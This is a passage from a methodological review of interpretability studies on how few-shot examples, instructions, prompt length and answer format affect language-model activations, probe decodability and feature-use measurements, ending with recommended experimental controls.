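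Some properties of the activations stay nearly constant while accuracy changes a lot. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) had language models sort sentences into five emotions and measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the emotions in the activations. With five examples in the prompt, separability in the last layer barely changed, although accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on the examples. Even with the worst examples, the emotions were still well separated in the activations, but the model's output layer did not map those activations to the right word.

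Decodability did stay flat, and prompt length is unlikely to explain this, because every prompt had five examples. But decodability is only weak evidence about whether the model uses a feature. Kirsanov and colleagues also found cases in which decodability and accuracy moved in opposite directions. A plain instruction gave better accuracy than a handful of examples, although the emotions were less separable under the instruction.

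### Equal decodability, greater use

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) combined the within-model design with an intervention. They placed the names of fruits on a grid and gave the model a list of fruits visited on a random walk between neighbouring squares. The model then saw a few pairs of fruits in which the second was two steps to the right of the first, and had to complete a new pair. Earlier work had found that language models fail at this. Matsutani and colleagues added up to 32 complete worked examples, each with the fruits in different places, and kept the final question the same. Accuracy improved in all three Qwen3 models and on all five grid shapes.

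Probes identified which fruits were neighbours about equally well regardless of how many examples the prompt contained. But a probe trained on prompts with examples failed on prompts without them, because the model encoded the information in different directions in its activations. A researcher who finds a feature's directions under one prompt and ablates them under another could therefore miss most of the feature and wrongly conclude that the model uses it less under the second prompt.

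Matsutani and colleagues therefore fitted new probes for each number of examples before removing the grid information. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions and changed the activations by the same amount. They measured the proportional drop in the probability of the right answer after each removal, then subtracted the drop caused by the random removal from the drop caused by the grid removal. The difference was larger with examples than without. They conclude that examples increase the use of the grid representation, but that this explains only part of the gain in accuracy, since models may also learn shortcuts such as ruling out some of the fruits.

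Ability may account for some of the increase. Suppose a model chooses among sixteen fruits, and removing the grid information leaves it guessing, with a 6.25% chance of being right. If the right answer's probability was 10% before the removal, it falls by 38%, and if it was 60%, it falls by 90%. A model that consistently moves left instead of right would show almost no fall, even though its answer depends entirely on the grid. The random control does not correct for the 6.25% floor. Measuring how much the probabilities of *all* the fruits change would, because it would also detect when wrong answers depend on the grid.

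### Longer prompts

Examples also make a prompt longer, and the extra length can change the activations regardless of what the examples contain. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, tested this with twelve models on two Ukrainian-language tasks, sorting news texts by topic and predicting court case outcomes. The prompts with examples were five to eight times as long as those without.

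Ovcharov measured how far the examples shifted the activations at the position where the model answers, using 1 minus the cosine similarity. A second measurement replaced the examples with random text of the same length. Subtracting one from the other leaves the part that comes from content:

content shift = (shift with examples) − (shift with random text).

Llama 3.3 70B was the only model that did worse on both tasks when given examples. Its shift on the news task was 0.319 with examples and 0.252 with random text, so length accounted for 79% of it. Falcon3 7B had almost the same total shift, 0.327, but only 31% came from length, and its accuracy on the news task doubled. Without the random-text control, the two models would seem to respond to examples in the same way.

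The 79% is an extreme case. In nine of the twelve models, length explained less than a third of the shift, and in Qwen3 32B it explained only 11%. The share varies so much that no single correction for length would work for every model.

Ovcharov reports that the content shift predicts which models benefit from examples on the news task, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across ten models, and that the total shift does not, with a correlation of 0.20. But the second figure is not a rank correlation. The rank correlation for the total shift, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.41. The length control seems to strengthen an existing positive relationship, but ten models are too few to say by how much.

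Ovcharov also blocked attention from the last token of Llama's prompt to the examples. Accuracy on the news task was 58.3% without examples, 55.9% with them, and 59.3% with them but with attention blocked. Blocking leaves the prompt's length unchanged, so this suggests that the content of the examples lowered accuracy, not the added length. But the recovery amounts to about seven of 204 questions, in one model with compressed weights, and the original drop was not statistically significant. Other tokens could also still attend to the examples and pass information to the last token.

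### Instructions and examples recruit different components

Instructions avoid most of the extra length, but they may make the model do the task differently. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) studied this with function vectors, which capture the task a prompt specifies. To build one, researchers take each attention head's typical output on a task, insert it while the model processes an uninformative prompt, and measure how much it raises the probability of the right answer. They then add up the outputs of the heads that raise it most. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make the model do the task without being told to.

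Davidson and colleagues built these vectors for about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, once from examples and once from short instructions. They then compared the twenty most important heads for each method. The two sets shared four heads in Llama-3.1-8B and seven in Llama-3.2-3B. Two random sets of twenty would share fewer than one on average, so the mechanisms overlap, but most of the heads differ.

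Adding both vectors usually improved accuracy more than adding either one, as we would expect if they carried different information. In some models, though, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit comes from making a larger change to the activations.

A model may thus depend on different heads with instructions than with examples, even when it is equally accurate with both. If a researcher picks the heads using examples and ablates them under both prompts, accuracy will probably fall more with examples, even if the model uses the feature just as much with instructions. The researcher has to find the heads separately for each prompt, as with the directions in the grid study.

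The effects of different components can be hard to separate even when every prompt includes examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads, which help a model continue repeated patterns. Ablating induction heads lowered accuracy on tasks with ten examples more than ablating random heads did. But when the ablation spared induction heads that also ranked among the top function-vector heads, it had about as small an effect as ablating random heads in models with more than a billion parameters.

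### Two scores that move in opposite directions

Early work found that adding examples to a prompt changes activations and accuracy together. In *Decoding In-Context Learning*, Yousefi, Betthauser and colleagues (2023) gave two language models the coordinates of several points on a line and asked for another point. With more points, the models' errors shrank and probes became better at reading the line's slope from the activations. In a reading task, an added example shifted attention towards the relevant sentence, and accuracy was higher when that sentence received more attention. The study made no interventions, so these results are only correlations. Each extra point also lengthened the prompt and supplied more information about the slope, which could have helped the probe directly.

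More recent work shows that such correlations depend on the task. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured how straight a path the activations of Gemma-2-27B follow from one token to the next. When the text was a random walk on a grid of words, more context made the path straighter and helped the model tell neighbouring words from others (*r* = 0.87). In tasks with question-and-answer examples, the path straightened through the fixed formatting between question and answer, which contains no information about the right answer, but not consistently through the answer itself. A score averaged over the whole prompt could therefore rise with the number of examples just because the template repeats.

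Interventions can disagree as well. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, had models name the word that fits a description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". The accuracy of Llama-3.1 70B rose from 74.6% with one example to 88.0% with 24. The researchers found a set of directions in the middle and late layers that encode the concepts, and intervened on them in two ways:

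- Ablation removed those directions and measured the fall in the log-probability of the right word. The fall became smaller with more examples.
- Transfer took the difference between two concepts under one set of examples and added it to the activations under another set, to turn one word into the other. Its effect became larger with more examples.

Judged by ablation, the model used these directions less as it improved. Judged by transfer, it used them more.

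Changes in ability could partly explain both trends. The same damage lowers the right word's log-probability less when that word is already likely, so the effect of ablation would shrink as the model improved. The transfer score isn't limited in this way, since it measures the change in the log-ratio of the two words' probabilities. It can grow as the model becomes more certain, because a successful transfer then has to reverse a larger log-ratio.

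Xu and colleagues also made the same change within a single set of examples, which gives a baseline. With more examples, the effect of transferring between sets came close to the effect within one set. Greater certainty should raise both effects, so the narrowing gap is better evidence of a real change. It suggests that the arrangement of the concepts became more similar across prompts, but not that the model used them more.

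### Answer formats

A model may also have an ability that the answer format hides. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) borrowed from developmental psychology the idea of task demands, which are difficulties unrelated to the ability a test is meant to measure, such as a child's trouble understanding the question.

They gave thirteen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters harder and easier versions of the same tests. In the harder version of the reasoning problems, the model had to produce the answer. In the easier version, it only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. For grammar, the model had to say which of two sentences was more correct in the harder version. In the easier one, they compared the probabilities it gave to "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs".

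Models usually did better on the easier versions, and the gap tended to be larger in smaller models. This dependence on size was statistically significant for three of the four abilities tested, but not for problems with a tempting wrong answer. The Pythia models mostly did not follow the pattern. OLMo 7B also showed abilities earlier in training when tested on the easier versions.

A feature-use score that requires a model to write the correct new answer after a swap will therefore tend to be too low for small models, so part of an apparent rise in feature use with model size may come from the answer format. Scoring the same swaps by the relative probabilities of the candidate answers would show how large that part is.

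Scoring a model by its probabilities instead of its written answers comes closest to changing measured ability while the feature stays fixed. The prompt is the same, so the activations before the answer are also the same, and only the way the researcher reads the output changes. Asking the model which sentence is more correct, however, changes the activations because it changes the prompt.

Scoring the type of answer separately can also help. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) names task competence as a confounder in studies of how models represent instructions. Besides exact accuracy, it measures how often the answer is of a valid type, even if it is wrong. A model that gives Lyon as the capital of France has at least identified the task as naming a city. If a prompt raises accuracy only by making more answers valid, the format may also explain an accompanying rise in a feature-use score.

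### Controls for a prompt-based study

A study that compares prompts of different lengths needs a control prompt padded with irrelevant text. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, compared relevant instructions with lists of random words in three small, older models. The relevant instructions did not reliably make the task's categories easier to decode, and the random words sometimes helped. Without the random-word lists, researchers could have attributed some of these gains to the meaning of the instructions.

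The choice of irrelevant text also matters. Davidson and colleagues used passages of ordinary text, instructions for other tasks, and random sequences to which the model assigned about the same probability as the real instruction. An instruction for another task still gives the model a task, so comparing it with the real instruction isolates what is specific to the task being studied. For prompts with examples, they shuffled the answers among the questions, which keeps the length and nearly all the wording the same.

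*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) uses an even stricter control. Its paired prompts have the same length, positions, examples and final question, and differ only in the numbers that indicate whether the task is addition or subtraction. This is possible because the inputs are artificial vectors. In ordinary language, changing the task almost always changes the wording in other ways too.

Researchers need to check the effect of answer format separately. If the score rises with accuracy when the model writes its answers, but stays flat when researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, the rise probably comes from the demands of writing an answer.

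Finally, the study should change ability in more than one way, for example by varying the number of examples, the choice of examples and the wording of the instructions. If all the points for one model fall on the same line, the prompts probably have no large direct effect on the score, because each method would have to distort the score by the same amount at the same accuracy. If the lines separate, as they did for D's extra instruction, at least one method changes the score by a route other than accuracy, and the researcher cannot use the slope as a correction until they know which method does so. Researchers could start by changing the examples while keeping their number fixed, which changed accuracy by about 50 points in Kirsanov and colleagues' experiment with little change in length.
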